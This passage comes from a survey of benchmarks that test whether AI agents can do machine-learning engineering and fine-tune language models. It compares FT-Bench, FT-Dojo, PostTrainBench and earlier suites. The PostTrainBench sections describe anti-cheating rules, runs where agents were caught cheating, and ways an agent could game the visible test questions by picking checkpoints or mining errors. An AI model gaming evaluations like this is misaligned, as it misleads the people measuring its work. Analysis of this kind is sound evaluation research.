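Starace and colleagues found the same pattern on PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agent receives a paper but may not look at the paper's original code. It submits a repository of its own code with a script that reruns the experiments, which the examiners run on a fresh machine. A language model then grades the result against a rubric, a tree of requirements that the examiners wrote with one of each paper's authors. The model marks each of the smallest requirements, of which the 20 rubrics contain 8,316, as met or not met. Each higher requirement's score is a weighted average of the scores directly below it. On human-graded submissions,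 the grading model reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would be full agreement with the human grades and random marking gives about 0.5.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main test, with 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The human figure is the best of three attempts at each paper, which favours the humans somewhat. o1 led at first but improved little after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

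Some PaperBench requirements concern fine-tuning. One requires the agent to fine-tune GPT-2 XL on a given dataset with the settings listed in the appendix of the paper being replicated. Since that paper fixes the data and the settings, the agent makes none of the choices that take up most of a fine-tuning project. The agents' scripts could also run for up to 12 hours but took only 5.5 minutes on average.

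These agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, and some newer models make better use of long time budgets. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was still raising Gemma's score in its last round of training, though this was a single run.

### The NanoGPT speedrun: recover a known improvement

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers try to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The clock stops when the model's loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Between June 2024 and May 2025, the contestants brought the time down from 45 minutes to under three. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks out of the successive records. The agent gets the training script of one record, sometimes with hints about the next, and hands in a faster script. Its score is the fraction of the human speedup that it recovers:

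$$\text{FSR} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old record is ten minutes, the new one eight, and the agent's script takes nine, the score is 0.5. Without hints, every agent averaged below 0.2. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best average, 0.46, when given three kinds of hints, including pseudocode of the change. When it had to build on its own earlier scripts instead of the human ones, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. These results are from 2025 and are weak evidence about current agents. The task is real language-model training, but the agent is scored only on how quickly its script trains a model to a set quality, with no credit for exceeding that quality.

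### MLGym: from test to training ground

*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) offers 13 tasks, ranging from image classification and language modelling to strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. What the agent submits varies by task, and each task has its own evaluator to score it. According to *ML-AutoResearch*, researchers usually report whether the agent beats the supplied baseline, along with an overall measure that accounts for its intermediate submissions. In the original tests, the models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually beat the baseline, mostly by finding better hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They came up with no new methods.

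Nathani and colleagues designed MLGym for training agents as well as testing them. An evaluator that scores every submission can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) extends this approach with OpenMLE-Gym, which automatically builds machine-learning tasks, with their own data and evaluators, for training agents. An agent trained this way may have practised many problems like those in MLE-bench. If it then wins more medals, it may well have become better at Kaggle competitions, but we can't tell from the medals alone whether it has also become better at choosing data for a language model.

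## Why do these benchmarks leave out the training of language models, and is the gap real?

Before 2026, few benchmarks measured how well an agent could train language models. In April 2026, Ma and colleagues presented TREX, an agent for fine-tuning, and FT-Bench, a benchmark of ten fine-tuning tasks. They argue that existing benchmarks concentrate on writing code and machine-learning engineering, and leave a substantial gap in coverage of large language model (LLM) training. As evidence, they reviewed five older benchmarks with 210 tasks in total and found three tasks that involve LLM fine-tuning.

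### Three tasks out of 210

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning tasks in Ma and colleagues' count | Related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench | 0 of 13 | BabyLM: train a language model on ten million words |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0 of 102 | Unlikely, since every reference program finishes within ten minutes |
| RE-Bench | 1 of 7 | The one problem is to fine-tune a small language model |
| MLE-bench | 2 of 75 | At least 12 competitions on text |
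| MLGym | 0 of 13 | Includes language modelling |

Most of these numbers look right if fine-tuning means only further training an existing language model. BabyLM is closer to pretraining, so it doesn't count. By the same rule, none of the 19 tasks in the NanoGPT speedrun, which Ma and colleagues leave out of their table, would count, although all of them involve training a language model.

The figure for MLE-bench is harder to check because Ma and colleagues don't name the two competitions. Chan and colleagues report results for their categories "Finetuning LLMs" and "Training LMs" but don't list the competitions in either. We can estimate the size of "Training LMs" from the standard errors. o1-preview's medal rate in that category is 33.3%, with a standard error of 8.0 percentage points, which implies about 35 attempts from $n \approx p(1-p)/\text{SE}^2$. o1-preview made about 16 attempts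 at each competition, so the category probably has two competitions, and GPT-4o's figures give the same number. Ma and colleagues may have meant these two. But "Finetuning LLMs" must also contain at least one competition, and a count of fine-tuning tasks would be unlikely to leave it out, so we can't tell which two they meant.

The list of competitions contains one strong candidate, lmsys-chatbot-arena. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, supplied over 55,000 conversations and asked for a model that predicts which of two answers a user will prefer. A reward model does the same job in preference training. But MLE-bench scores only the predictions, not the model that makes them.

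At least 11 other competitions on the list deal with text, including scoring essays, matching phrases from patents and detecting insults in online comments. Today, fine-tuning a small language model would be a sensible approach to most of them. So MLE-bench has about a dozen tasks where fine-tuning is a natural method, but none where the agent hands in the fine-tuned model itself.

### What sets fine-tuning apart

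Ma and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning is hard for agents. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave similar reasons a few weeks earlier in *FT-Dojo*, a benchmark of 13 fine-tuning tasks.

On Kaggle, the organisers supply the data. Chan and colleagues excluded competitions that required a download from another website. The LMSYS competition came with conversations and the users' verdicts, so an agent could start training almost at once. In FT-Bench's CS-Bench task, the agent has to improve a model's answers to questions from 26 subfields of computer science, but it receives no training examples. It has to find or write the questions and make sure that the answers are right. FT-Dojo provides 40,315 training problems for competition mathematics, but 82% of them lack a solution, so the agent has to discard those or get solutions elsewhere, perhaps from another language model. Ma and colleagues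 report that TREX made progress more easily on tasks that came with a training set. That fits their argument, though those tasks also differ from the others in ways besides their data.

Ma and colleagues also point out that a code patch fits into an agent's context and a training set doesn't. The typical SWE-bench fix is short, while the first training run in the Gemma project used over 200,000 coding exercises. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, one of the models Rank and colleagues tested, can take in 400,000 tokens at once, or about two tokens per exercise. But Kaggle data can also be too large to fit, as with the millions of atom pairs in the coupling competition. In both cases, the agent writes a program to process the data and looks at a sample. Fine-tuning differs from Kaggle in how much a program can check, because a wrong step in a fluent mathematical solution is harder for a program to find than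 an impossible distance between two atoms.

Trials also take longer. Checking a SWE-bench patch takes seconds or minutes, and on MLE-bench the AIDE scaffold could try up to 500 solutions in 24 hours. At the speed of the first Gemma run, one pass through 20,000 examples takes about 45 minutes, so 500 trials of that size would occupy a GPU for more than two weeks. Ma and colleagues conclude that evolutionary methods, which generate many candidates and keep the best, are inefficient or even infeasible for LLM training, and they limited TREX to 20 rounds per task. Li and colleagues report that on a task of checking facts against tables, the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands went through 410 events in a single round before time ran out. Their own agent, which tests its data and settings on a small sample before full training, completed seven rounds in ten hours.

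Finally, an agent that fine-tunes a language model learns less from its score about what went wrong. In MLE-bench's taxi competition, a wrong prediction is a fare that is too high or too low. In one FT-Dojo task, the trained model has to add, remove or swap a group of atoms in a molecule written as a string of characters. It may write a string that describes no possible molecule, change the wrong group, or ramble and never give an answer, and each of these failures calls for different training data. FT-Dojo therefore returns the model's answers to the validation questions and the training loss curve along with the score. Ma and colleagues tested such feedback on two FT-Bench tasks and found that TREX scored higher when it could examine the failed answers. The difference is one of degree, because Kaggle competitors also look at loss curves and errors, and Chan and colleagues list debugging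 poorly performing models among the skills that MLE-bench tests.

### Why the designers left it out

These difficulties don't by themselves explain why earlier designers left out fine-tuning. The ten-minute limit is enough to explain the omission in ScienceAgentBench. Cost is a weaker explanation for MLE-bench, which was already expensive to run. On top of the 1,800 GPU hours for a full pass, o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. Chan and colleagues suggest a "lite" version for users who find this too expensive. A full pass of PostTrainBench takes at most 280 GPU hours, which Rank and colleagues estimate would cost up to $840. PostTrainBench uses the much more powerful H100, but MLE-bench's A10 could also have handled some fine-tuning. The weights of a four-billion-parameter model take up about 8 GB at two bytes each, which leaves enough of the A10's 24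 GB for LoRA.

The selection rules explain more. Chan and colleagues wanted to compare agents with people, which Kaggle's leaderboards made possible, and they accepted only competitions with a metric that they could compute on their own machines. An agent that collects its data from the web is harder to test repeatably, because the web changes. There is also no leaderboard of human teams for a task like fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval in ten hours. Leaving out open-ended fine-tuning therefore made the tests easier to repeat and allowed comparison with people. But it also means that Chan and colleagues somewhat overstate how well their tasks reflect the day-to-day skills of machine-learning engineers at frontier laboratories.

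*FML-bench* criticises MLE-bench for putting too much emphasis on data pipelines, while Ma and colleagues find too little data work in the older benchmarks. These criticisms can both be right, because loading and reshaping a supplied dataset is a different job from deciding what a model should learn from. The survey in *FML-bench* also suggests that the gap extends beyond the five benchmarks in the count. DSBench consists of 466 data-analysis tasks and 74 modelling tasks from Kaggle and ModelOff, a financial-modelling competition. ML-Dev-Bench does ask agents to improve existing models, but in narrow tasks such as classification and segmentation.

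### DataEnvGym and LaMDAgent

Researchers had automated parts of post-training well before 2026. Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *DataEnvGym*, built a testbed in which an agent writes training data for another model, the student. The testbed first evaluates the student and passes the results $s_t$ to the agent. The agent makes a plan and turns it into training examples $d_t$. A fixed program then fine-tunes the student on them and evaluates it again:

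$$m_{t+1} = \text{Train}(m_t, d_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{Eval}(m_{t+1})$$

In the most open version, the agent sees a list of the student's answers and decides freely what examples to write. Another version sorts the answers by skill, such as algebra, to show the agent where the student is weak. In the most structured version, the agent decides only whether to add subskills to each skill or redistribute the examples among its existing subskills.

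The students improved by an average of 4.8 percentage points on the mathematics benchmark MATH, 1.8 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and 20.8 on MnMs, a test of tool use. Khan and colleagues also ran agents that could not see how the student had done. The agents with feedback did better by 3.5 points in the open version and 1.1 in the most structured one. This supports the point about feedback, and DataEnvGym appeared about a year and a half before TREX. But its agent doesn't look for existing datasets or choose how to train.

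*LaMDAgent* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2025) let the agent choose the training steps but supplied the data. The agent, GPT-4o, chose from a set of datasets, models and two operations. The operations were SFT and model merging, which combines the weights of two models into a new one. In each round, GPT-4o picked an operation and its inputs, the software carried it out and scored the new model, and GPT-4o updated its notes on what had worked. Later rounds could use the new model, so over 100 rounds the agent could build a sequence of steps, such as training on arithmetic first and then on all the data.

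The gains were modest. In one experiment, Yano and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and 1,000 training examples each for arithmetic, common sense and trivia. The sequence that did best on the validation questions averaged 45.8% on eight tests, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on all the examples at once. GPT-4o beat random choices from the same menu by 4.7 points on the validation questions, but by only 1.9 points on the test questions for the three target skills. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick the best of 100 models on a small validation set. In another experiment, the agent raised an instruct model's tool-use accuracy by 9.0 points without making it worse at following instructions.

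LaMDAgent also weakens the claim that fine-tuning rules out methods with many trials. It could run a hundred rounds because the model and the datasets were small. Yano and colleagues found that an agent can search with less data to save compute and then apply the result to more data, though moving from a smaller model to a larger one caused problems.

### Three claims in six weeks

Li and colleagues published FT-Dojo on 2 March 2026 and stated that no prior work had tackled end-to-end LLM fine-tuning with agents. The same month, Rank and colleagues wrote in their PostTrainBench paper that no existing benchmark measured the ability of frontier agents to perform post-training. In April, Ma and colleagues called FT-Bench the first benchmark dedicated entirely to end-to-end LLM fine-tuning, but their comparison includes neither FT-Dojo nor PostTrainBench. FT-Dojo has a better claim to being first,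 given its date and subject. The overlapping claims were probably unintentional, since papers like these take months to prepare.

The statement by Li and colleagues is harder to reconcile with LaMDAgent, which Yano and colleagues had presented at a major language-processing conference in November 2025 and had also described as building end-to-end post-training pipelines with an LLM agent. The two statements are compatible only if "end-to-end" includes making the training data from raw sources, which LaMDAgent doesn't require because its agent chooses from ready-made datasets.

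Every group that publishes a benchmark has a reason to claim it fills a gap, so the claim alone is weak evidence. But three groups built similar benchmarks at about the same time, which is stronger evidence that the gap is real.

### Do coding scores predict fine-tuning scores?

The lack of fine-tuning benchmarks would have made little practical difference if agents that repair software well also fine-tune well. Rank and colleagues offer some evidence that they do not. The untrained base models averaged 7.5% on PostTrainBench. The average was also 7.5% with GLM-4.7 as the agent, 7.2% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 9.3% with MiniMax M2.1, although Rank and colleagues describe these agents' performance on other benchmarks as strong.

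The scores of GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking can't show that these agents made poor decisions about data. For both agents, the averages on five of the seven target benchmarks are identical to those of the base models to the first decimal, and even bad training would have changed some of them. Rank and colleagues assign the base model's score to any run in which they detect cheating, and they may also have done so for runs that produced no working model. An agent that submits the original weights gets the same score. Qwen3 Max, another agent near the baseline, often stopped after 30 minutes to three hours without leaving valid weights.

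The scaffold also complicates the comparison. GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax M2.1 each ran once per configuration in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 7.7% in OpenCode but 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% in OpenCode, so the scaffold doesn't prevent a good result.

A comparison within one scaffold is more telling, and it shows no benefit from specialising in code. GPT-5.2 averaged 21.4% over three runs, while GPT-5.2 Codex, the version specialised for coding, averaged 17.2%. Variation between runs would not readily explain a gap that large, but GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours, which may have lowered its score.

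Scores on both fine-tuning and coding benchmarks have risen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9% on PostTrainBench, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% about half a year later. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points in the six months before February 2026. General progress in the models probably drives both increases, but by then coding scores no longer separated the leading models the way fine-tuning scores did.

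### How much was missing

In early 2026, the gap in benchmarks was real and almost complete. None of the five benchmarks counted tested, across a range of tasks, whether an agent could choose its own data and method and produce a better language model. RE-Bench came closest, but with only a single problem. DataEnvGym fixed the training, and LaMDAgent fixed the choice of data.

The gap in skills was smaller. Agents on the older benchmarks already had to write and debug training scripts, hold back test data and work within a time limit. They had little need to construct training data for a language model, read the model's answers to work out which examples it lacked, or decide which of a few expensive runs was worth making. Ma and colleagues describe a gap in "frontier LLM training tasks", but FT-Bench doesn't test training at the frontier. In their experiments, TREX trained a model with 1.7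 billion parameters on at most 50,000 examples at a time.

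## What tasks do the end-to-end fine-tuning benchmarks set?

FT-Bench, FT-Dojo and PostTrainBench all require an agent to choose data, train a language model on it and return a better model. Their rules differ on which model the agent starts with, where it may get its data and how much compute it may use. These differences affect which skills the results can measure, because an agent can only show skills that the rules allow it to use.

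### FT-Bench: ten tasks from papers and competitions

Ma and colleagues chose ten tasks, looking for ones that came from real research or industry but were small enough for an agent to run many experiments on each. The table gives the number of examples supplied for training, validation (checking progress) and testing. A dash means they list no such set or don't give its size.

| Task | What the trained model has to do | Training | Validation | Test |
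|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench | Write a clinical note from a conversation between doctor and patient | 335 | 100 | 600 |
| TOMG-Bench | Edit, optimise or generate a molecule as instructed | 90,000 | 500 | 2,200 |
| oMeBench | Predict the steps of an organic reaction | 2,200 | 293 | – |
| HoC | Label abstracts of cancer papers by the features of cancer they discuss | 1,108 | 157 | 315 |
| CS-Bench | Answer computer science questions in Chinese and English | – | 194 | 1,711 |
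| OpenFinData | Answer financial questions, some with calculations | – | – | 650 |
| SST-2 | Say whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 |
| EconlogicQA | Put economic events in their logical order | 260 | 130 | 130 |
| GTA | Use software tools to complete a request in several steps | – | – | 229 |
| LawBench | Do 20 kinds of Chinese legal task | – | – | 5,000 |

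Six of the ten tasks come with training data. The agent may ignore this data, add to it from the web or write examples of its own. For the other four, it has to build the whole training set. Each task description also states the goal, the metric and the experiment settings.

The metrics measure different things. On ACI-Bench, the score depends on how many words the model's note shares with a reference note. Ma and colleagues use only CS-Bench's multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which a program can mark. On TOMG-Bench, 40% of the score is for writing a string that describes a possible molecule and 60% is for meeting the instruction, so a model that always writes possible molecules but never follows the instruction would score 0.4.

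SST-2 is an odd choice for a benchmark of this kind because it leaves little room to show how well an agent can train a model. The task dates from 2013, and Qwen3-1.7B, the model that agents train in FT-Bench, gets 95.8% of it right before any fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B, a reference model with more than a hundred times as many parameters, gets 97.0%, a difference of about 22 of the 1,821 test sentences. HoC, from 2016, is also an old task, but it leaves more room for improvement because Qwen3-1.7B scores only 0.462 out of a possible 1 before fine-tuning.

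Ma and colleagues call Qwen3-1.7B their base model, but Rank and colleagues use that name for the instruct version and call the base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. FT-Bench agents therefore probably start with a model that already follows instructions, which would fit its high score on SST-2.

The agent gets up to 20 rounds per task, and each round can include many training runs of up to 50,000 examples each. The stated limit is on rounds, not hours. The TREX agent usually trains three to five variants in parallel each round, which adds up to 60 to 100 models over 20 rounds. Its first-round plan for TOMG-Bench has 11 variants, with different amounts of data, batch sizes, learning rates, numbers of epochs and LoRA matrix sizes. The published plans use four GPUs for each training run.

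Later plans for the same task show how much freedom the agent has with data. In round 4, TREX planned to take 10,000 molecules from ZINC-250K, a public collection, with equal numbers of low, medium and high drug-likeness. It chose this balance because training on a narrow range had made the model worse at handling other requests. In round 12, it planned to add 26,402 molecule descriptions written by chemists, because the instructions it had written were too rigid.

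### FT-Dojo: one pool of data for 13 tasks

FT-Dojo's 13 tasks fall into five domains, and the training data for all of them sits in one shared pool.

| Domain | What the trained model has to do | Training data in the pool | Test questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (1 task) | Solve problems from AIME 2025, an American school competition | 40,315 problems, 82% of them without a solution | 15 |
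| Patents (3) | Find earlier patents that count against a claim; decide whether the claim is allowed; find the decisive paragraph | 254,449 questions with answers but no reasoning | 100 |
| Chemistry (4) | Analyse, edit and optimise molecules; predict reactions | 23,223 examples with reasoning | 50 to 300 |
| Finance (1) | Answer questions from Chinese professional exams | 6,179 multiple-choice questions without reasoning | 100 |
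| Tables (4) | Analyse data, check facts, calculate and draw charts | 19,661 examples with reasoning | 25 to 197 |

The pool has about 344,000 examples, not all of which include reasoning. Stronger language models wrote the reasoning in the chemistry data, and 13 doctoral candidates checked it. The patent data has only questions and answers, so to train the model to reason before answering, the agent has to get the reasoning from somewhere else.

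An agent works in a closed software environment and deals with FT-Dojo through three interfaces:

- The Meta API describes the task, the available data and tools, and the permitted operations.
- The data repository contains the shared pool.
- The evaluator runs a submitted model on the validation questions. It returns the scores, the model's answers marked right or wrong, and the loss curve from training.

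Li and colleagues express the agent's goal as a formula. With $k$ for the current round, it reads

$$\theta_d^*, \theta_t^* = \arg\max_{\theta_d,\,\theta_t} F_\tau\big(\text{Train}(\theta_d(D), \theta_t; f^{(k-1)})\big)$$

Here $D$ is the pool, and the data strategy $\theta_d$ specifies which sources to use, what to filter out and how to format the rest. Applying it to the pool gives the training set $\theta_d(D)$. The training settings, such as the learning rate, are $\theta_t$. $\text{Train}$ produces a model from the data and the settings, and $F_\tau$ scores this model on task $\tau$. The feedback from the previous round is $f^{(k-1)}$, which is empty in the first round. The agent looks for the data strategy and settings that together give the highest score.

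One example is the task of deciding whether a patent claim is allowed, rejected because the invention isn't new, or rejected because it is obvious. The data strategy might be to select equal numbers of each outcome and have a language model write a reason for every decision. The settings might be two epochs at a low learning rate. If the feedback shows that the trained model confuses the two kinds of rejection, the agent might add examples on the border between them, and then need a different number of epochs. This is why the formula maximises over the data strategy and the settings together.

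An agent can't work out the maximum directly because each candidate needs its own training run. During the search, the agent sees scores only on the validation questions. At the end, it submits its best model to be scored on separate test questions. Li and colleagues randomly selected equal numbers of questions for the two sets, with at most 100 per subtask. The separation protects the final score from overfitting, but some of the sets are tiny. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, which leaves 15 for the test, so one problem is worth 6.7 percentage points.

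In Li and colleagues' March 2026 experiments, the agent started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had 12 hours on one B200, a GPU from a newer generation than the H100. The 12 hours covered everything, including the agent's deliberation, data cleaning and the final evaluation. The agent could run SFT on all the weights or with LoRA, using at most 2,000 examples per task. It could also call outside language models to clean data or write new examples, and their agent, FT-Agent, used GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini for this.

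Li and colleagues wanted to test decisions about training rather than the ability to get software running. According to RD-Agent's *FT-Agent for LLM Fine-Tuning*, the guide to the released code, FT-Agent prepares settings for LLaMA-Factory, an existing fine-tuning program, so it does not have to write its own. It evaluates models with OpenCompass, also an existing program. Li and colleagues gave the comparison agent, OpenHands, wrappers around the same two programs so that it would not fail because of a mistyped command.

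The version of the paper accepted at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, keeps the 13 tasks and five domains and adds comparisons with frontier agents and statistics from repeated runs. Li and colleagues now present FT-Dojo as a standard way to run and compare agents rather than a new collection of datasets. They also narrow their claim to be first, writing that nobody had systematically studied end-to-end fine-tuning as an interactive task for agents. This narrower claim is easier to reconcile with LaMDAgent.

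### PostTrainBench: 28 pairs of model and target

Rank and colleagues use four base models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. An agent trains each of them for each of seven target benchmarks, which makes 28 separate projects:

- AIME 2025, with competition mathematics
- GSM8K, with arithmetic word problems at primary-school level
- GPQA, with graduate-level science questions
- HumanEval, with short Python functions
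- BFCL, in which the model receives a request and the specification of a software function and has to write a call to the function with exactly the right values
- ArenaHard-Writing, in which GPT-5-mini compares the model's creative writing with that of Qwen3-1.7B
- HealthBench-Easy, with 245 medical conversations, which GPT-5-mini grades against rubrics

The last of these is their own selection from a larger OpenAI benchmark. They chose conversations of at least five turns whose rubric gives points mostly for completeness and has at most two criteria that deduct points.

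For each project, the agent has ten hours on one H100, with unrestricted internet access, to make the model excel at the named benchmark. The machine has common training libraries, an evaluation script and a timer, but no starter code, training data or suggested settings. The agent chooses the method, writes the training script and finds or makes the data. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but dropped it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

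The rules contain three main prohibitions. The agent may not:

- train on questions or answers from the target benchmark's test set
- change the evaluation script or its chat templates
- fine-tune any model other than the one supplied, which also rules out downloading the official instruct version

An AI judge reads the agent's code afterwards, and a run that breaks the rules on data or models gets the base model's score. The templates are fixed so that a higher score has to come from training and not from better prompts. The final model must also load with the packages that were on the machine at the start. An agent may install a newer library for its experiments, but it can't submit a model that depends on it.

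When GPT-5-mini grades the answers, the agent has an OpenAI key that it may use only for the evaluation script. Unlike an FT-Dojo agent, it therefore may not use OpenAI's models to write training data. It can still write examples itself. In one HealthBench-Easy run, Claude Opus 4.5 made up patient questions, such as one about several days of headaches, and wrote suitable answers. The judge's instructions also let an agent download and run other models. Distillation from an open model therefore seems to be allowed, but the teacher would have to run on the same GPU as the training and within the same ten hours.

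Rank and colleagues list the price of each agent's model calls "per run". The figures make sense only if a run covers all 28 projects, because the price listed for Claude Opus 4.5 is about $420, while its Gemma project cost only $4.62. On this reading, the model calls for all 28 projects cost $600 to $750 with Claude Opus 4.6, about $910 with Qwen3 Max and less than $35 with GPT-5.2. The GPU adds at most $30 per project. The total for Opus 4.6 is therefore at most about $1,600, or $57 per project, while with GPT-5.2 nearly all of the cost is for the GPU. Because of the expense, most of the less prominent agents attempted each project only once, while the leading agents attempted each one three times.

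The ICML version of the paper has the same time limit and hardware, but Rank and colleagues report a higher best score. These rules are from the original release, and versions 1.1 and 1.2 have come out since. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* still reports results on 28 projects, along with a Lite setting.

### The three designs side by side

| | FT-Bench | FT-Dojo | PostTrainBench |
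|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Qwen3-1.7B, probably the instruct version | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B |
| Tasks | 10 | 13 in five domains | 28: four models times seven target benchmarks |
| Data | Starting data for six tasks; web search and new examples allowed; at most 50,000 examples per training run | Shared pool of about 344,000 examples; other language models may write more; at most 2,000 examples per task | None supplied; any source except the test set; no cap |
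| Methods allowed | No stated restriction | SFT on all weights or with LoRA | Any |
| Compute | 20 rounds per task; four GPUs per training run in the published plans | 12 hours on one B200 | 10 hours on one H100 |
| Feedback | Score and failed answers after each round | Validation score, marked answers and loss curve | Evaluation script for the target benchmark, available at any time |
| What is handed in | The best round counts | The agent's best model, for a separate test | One model that runs in the original software environment |

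Some of these limits are experimental settings rather than fixed parts of the benchmark. FT-Dojo's time and hardware limits are adjustable, and Li and colleagues also ran some tasks with 5,000 examples or with a three-billion-parameter model. An FT-Dojo score is therefore hard to interpret without the settings used.

### Limits on data, time and method

A cap on training examples stops an agent from improving a model just by training on more data. It also prevents a mistake like the one in the Gemma project, where the agent's first run had too much data to finish in time. At the speed of that run, one pass through FT-Dojo's 2,000 examples would take less than five minutes. But an FT-Dojo agent gets no credit for correctly judging how much data it has time to train on.

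The cap of 2,000 training examples tests how well the agent selects data. For the patent decision, the pool has 136,211 examples, so the agent can use about one in 68. It may choose difficult cases, balance the three outcomes or add reasoning to a few good examples. Li and colleagues say that the cap simulates a shortage of data, but most FT-Dojo tasks supply plenty of data and limit only how much of it can go into the training set. A company with 136,211 labelled decisions would have no obvious reason to stop at 2,000. When Li and colleagues raised the cap to 5,000 on five of the tasks, the trained model got better at editing molecules and finding patent paragraphs but worse at drawing charts. They attribute the mixed result to the 12-hour limit, since processing and training on more data left less time for trying other ideas.

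FT-Bench's cap of 50,000 is much looser. Only two of the six supplied training sets exceed it, so in most tasks the cap matters only if the agent finds or writes a lot of extra data.

FT-Dojo and PostTrainBench limit the agent's time, so it has to decide whether each experiment is worth the hours it could spend on something else. FT-Bench instead limits the agent to 20 rounds and counts each one the same regardless of how long it takes. Under FT-Bench's rules, the Gemma agent's timeout would have used up at most one round.

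FT-Dojo also restricts agents to SFT in these experiments, so they can't decide to use GRPO. GRPO would be a natural method for the mathematics task once the model solves a few problems, because answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a program can check. PostTrainBench allows agents to use GRPO, but they have to judge for themselves whether ten hours are enough.

### A fixed pool or the open web

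A fixed pool gives every agent the same data, which makes comparisons fairer and easier to repeat. Designers can also remove test questions from it in advance, as Li and colleagues did. However, a fixed pool doesn't test how well an agent can find data.

FT-Dojo makes this step particularly easy, because the pool contains an obvious match for every task. The patent examples come from the training part of the same dataset as the test, and the finance questions come from the same collection of exams. For chemistry and tables, the training data was made to go with the target benchmark. The mathematics data includes problems from earlier years of the same competition. The agent still has to identify the right source and fix the problems in it.

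The agent still has some room for good ideas because it may combine sources. For the task of calculating with tables, FT-Agent decided that the model's weakness was arithmetic, not reading tables. Of the 2,000 training examples, it used 1,800 for table questions and 200 for competition mathematics. It couldn't have made this choice if each task had a separate dataset. The agent can also get some knowledge from outside the pool, since GPT-5 can write solutions that the pool lacks. Part of a good result may therefore be due to GPT-5's mathematical ability rather than the agent's decisions about training.

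Letting agents use the open web tests whether they can find data, but it also leaves them responsible for keeping test questions out of their training data. An example from FT-Bench shows how this can go wrong without any intent to cheat. TREX's plan to use ZINC-250K included the claim that the training molecules would not overlap with the test set, because the test molecules were an independent sample from ZINC-250K. That doesn't establish that the data was clean, since two independent samples from the same collection can share members. If the agent draws 10,000 of roughly 250,000 molecules and doesn't exclude those in the test, it should pick up about 4% of the test molecules. It is unclear how much this would help, because a test question requires an operation on a molecule, not just the molecule itself.

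### Base model or instruct model

Agents in FT-Dojo, and probably in FT-Bench, start with a model that can already hold a conversation and answer in a requested format, while agents in PostTrainBench start with a model that can't yet do this. The official release of Qwen3-1.7B, for example, is probably the starting model in FT-Bench, but PostTrainBench forbids agents to download it.

An agent that starts from a base model has more to do, because it must first teach the model the chat template, the end token and the expected answer format. There are many public recipes for this, so the early gains on PostTrainBench should come easily.

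Most of these early gains are unavailable with an instruct model. The agent has to find what the model still lacks, and careless training can destroy its existing strengths. FT-Dojo and FT-Bench are therefore closer to the situation of a company adapting a finished model to its own field, while PostTrainBench is closer to that of a developer who has just completed pretraining. Only PostTrainBench repeats every task on models from three developers, so it also tests whether an agent can cope with different models. A recipe that works for Qwen may fail for Gemma because of something as small as a missing file for images.

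### Tuning for a named target

In all three benchmarks, the agent knows which test the model will face. This makes progress easy to measure, but it also encourages the agent to prepare the model only for that test. For example, Rank and colleagues use only one section of BFCL, in which each question calls for a single function call in a fixed form, so an agent can fill the whole training set with such calls. If the model then loses the ability to write a letter, its score doesn't change, because none of the three benchmarks tests the trained model outside its task. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their agents produce more specialised models than the official releases, which have to be good at conversation, code, safety and much else.

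Some target benchmarks are broader than others. LawBench has 20 kinds of task, from recalling legal rules to applying them, so a model can't do well on it by learning one format. CS-Bench covers 26 subfields of computer science, so narrow training would help less, and an agent would have to decide how to divide its training examples among many topics.

The benchmarks also differ in whether the agent can see the questions that decide its score. In FT-Dojo, the agent can study its model's mistakes on the validation questions freely, since the final score comes from other questions. In PostTrainBench, the evaluation script runs the target benchmark itself, and the judge's instructions allow the agent to look at the questions as long as it doesn't train on them. An agent can therefore test ten checkpoints on those questions and submit the one with the highest score, which may be partly due to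 chance. It can also read which questions the model got wrong and look for similar training examples, which comes close to what the rules forbid. FT-Bench has validation questions for seven tasks. For OpenFinData, GTA and LawBench, Ma and colleagues list only test questions, so TREX may have used these to guide its 20 rounds.

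## What can be learned by testing data work or reinforcement learning alone?

The agent in the Gemma project finished with 37.3% on HumanEval, but this score doesn't show how much of the gain came from the dataset, the training settings or the answer format. Since April 2026, several groups have published benchmarks that leave only one part of such a project to the agent. In most of them, the agent changes the training data while the model, training program and tests stay the same, and one focuses on reinforcement learning.

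### Choosing 10,000 examples out of 665,000

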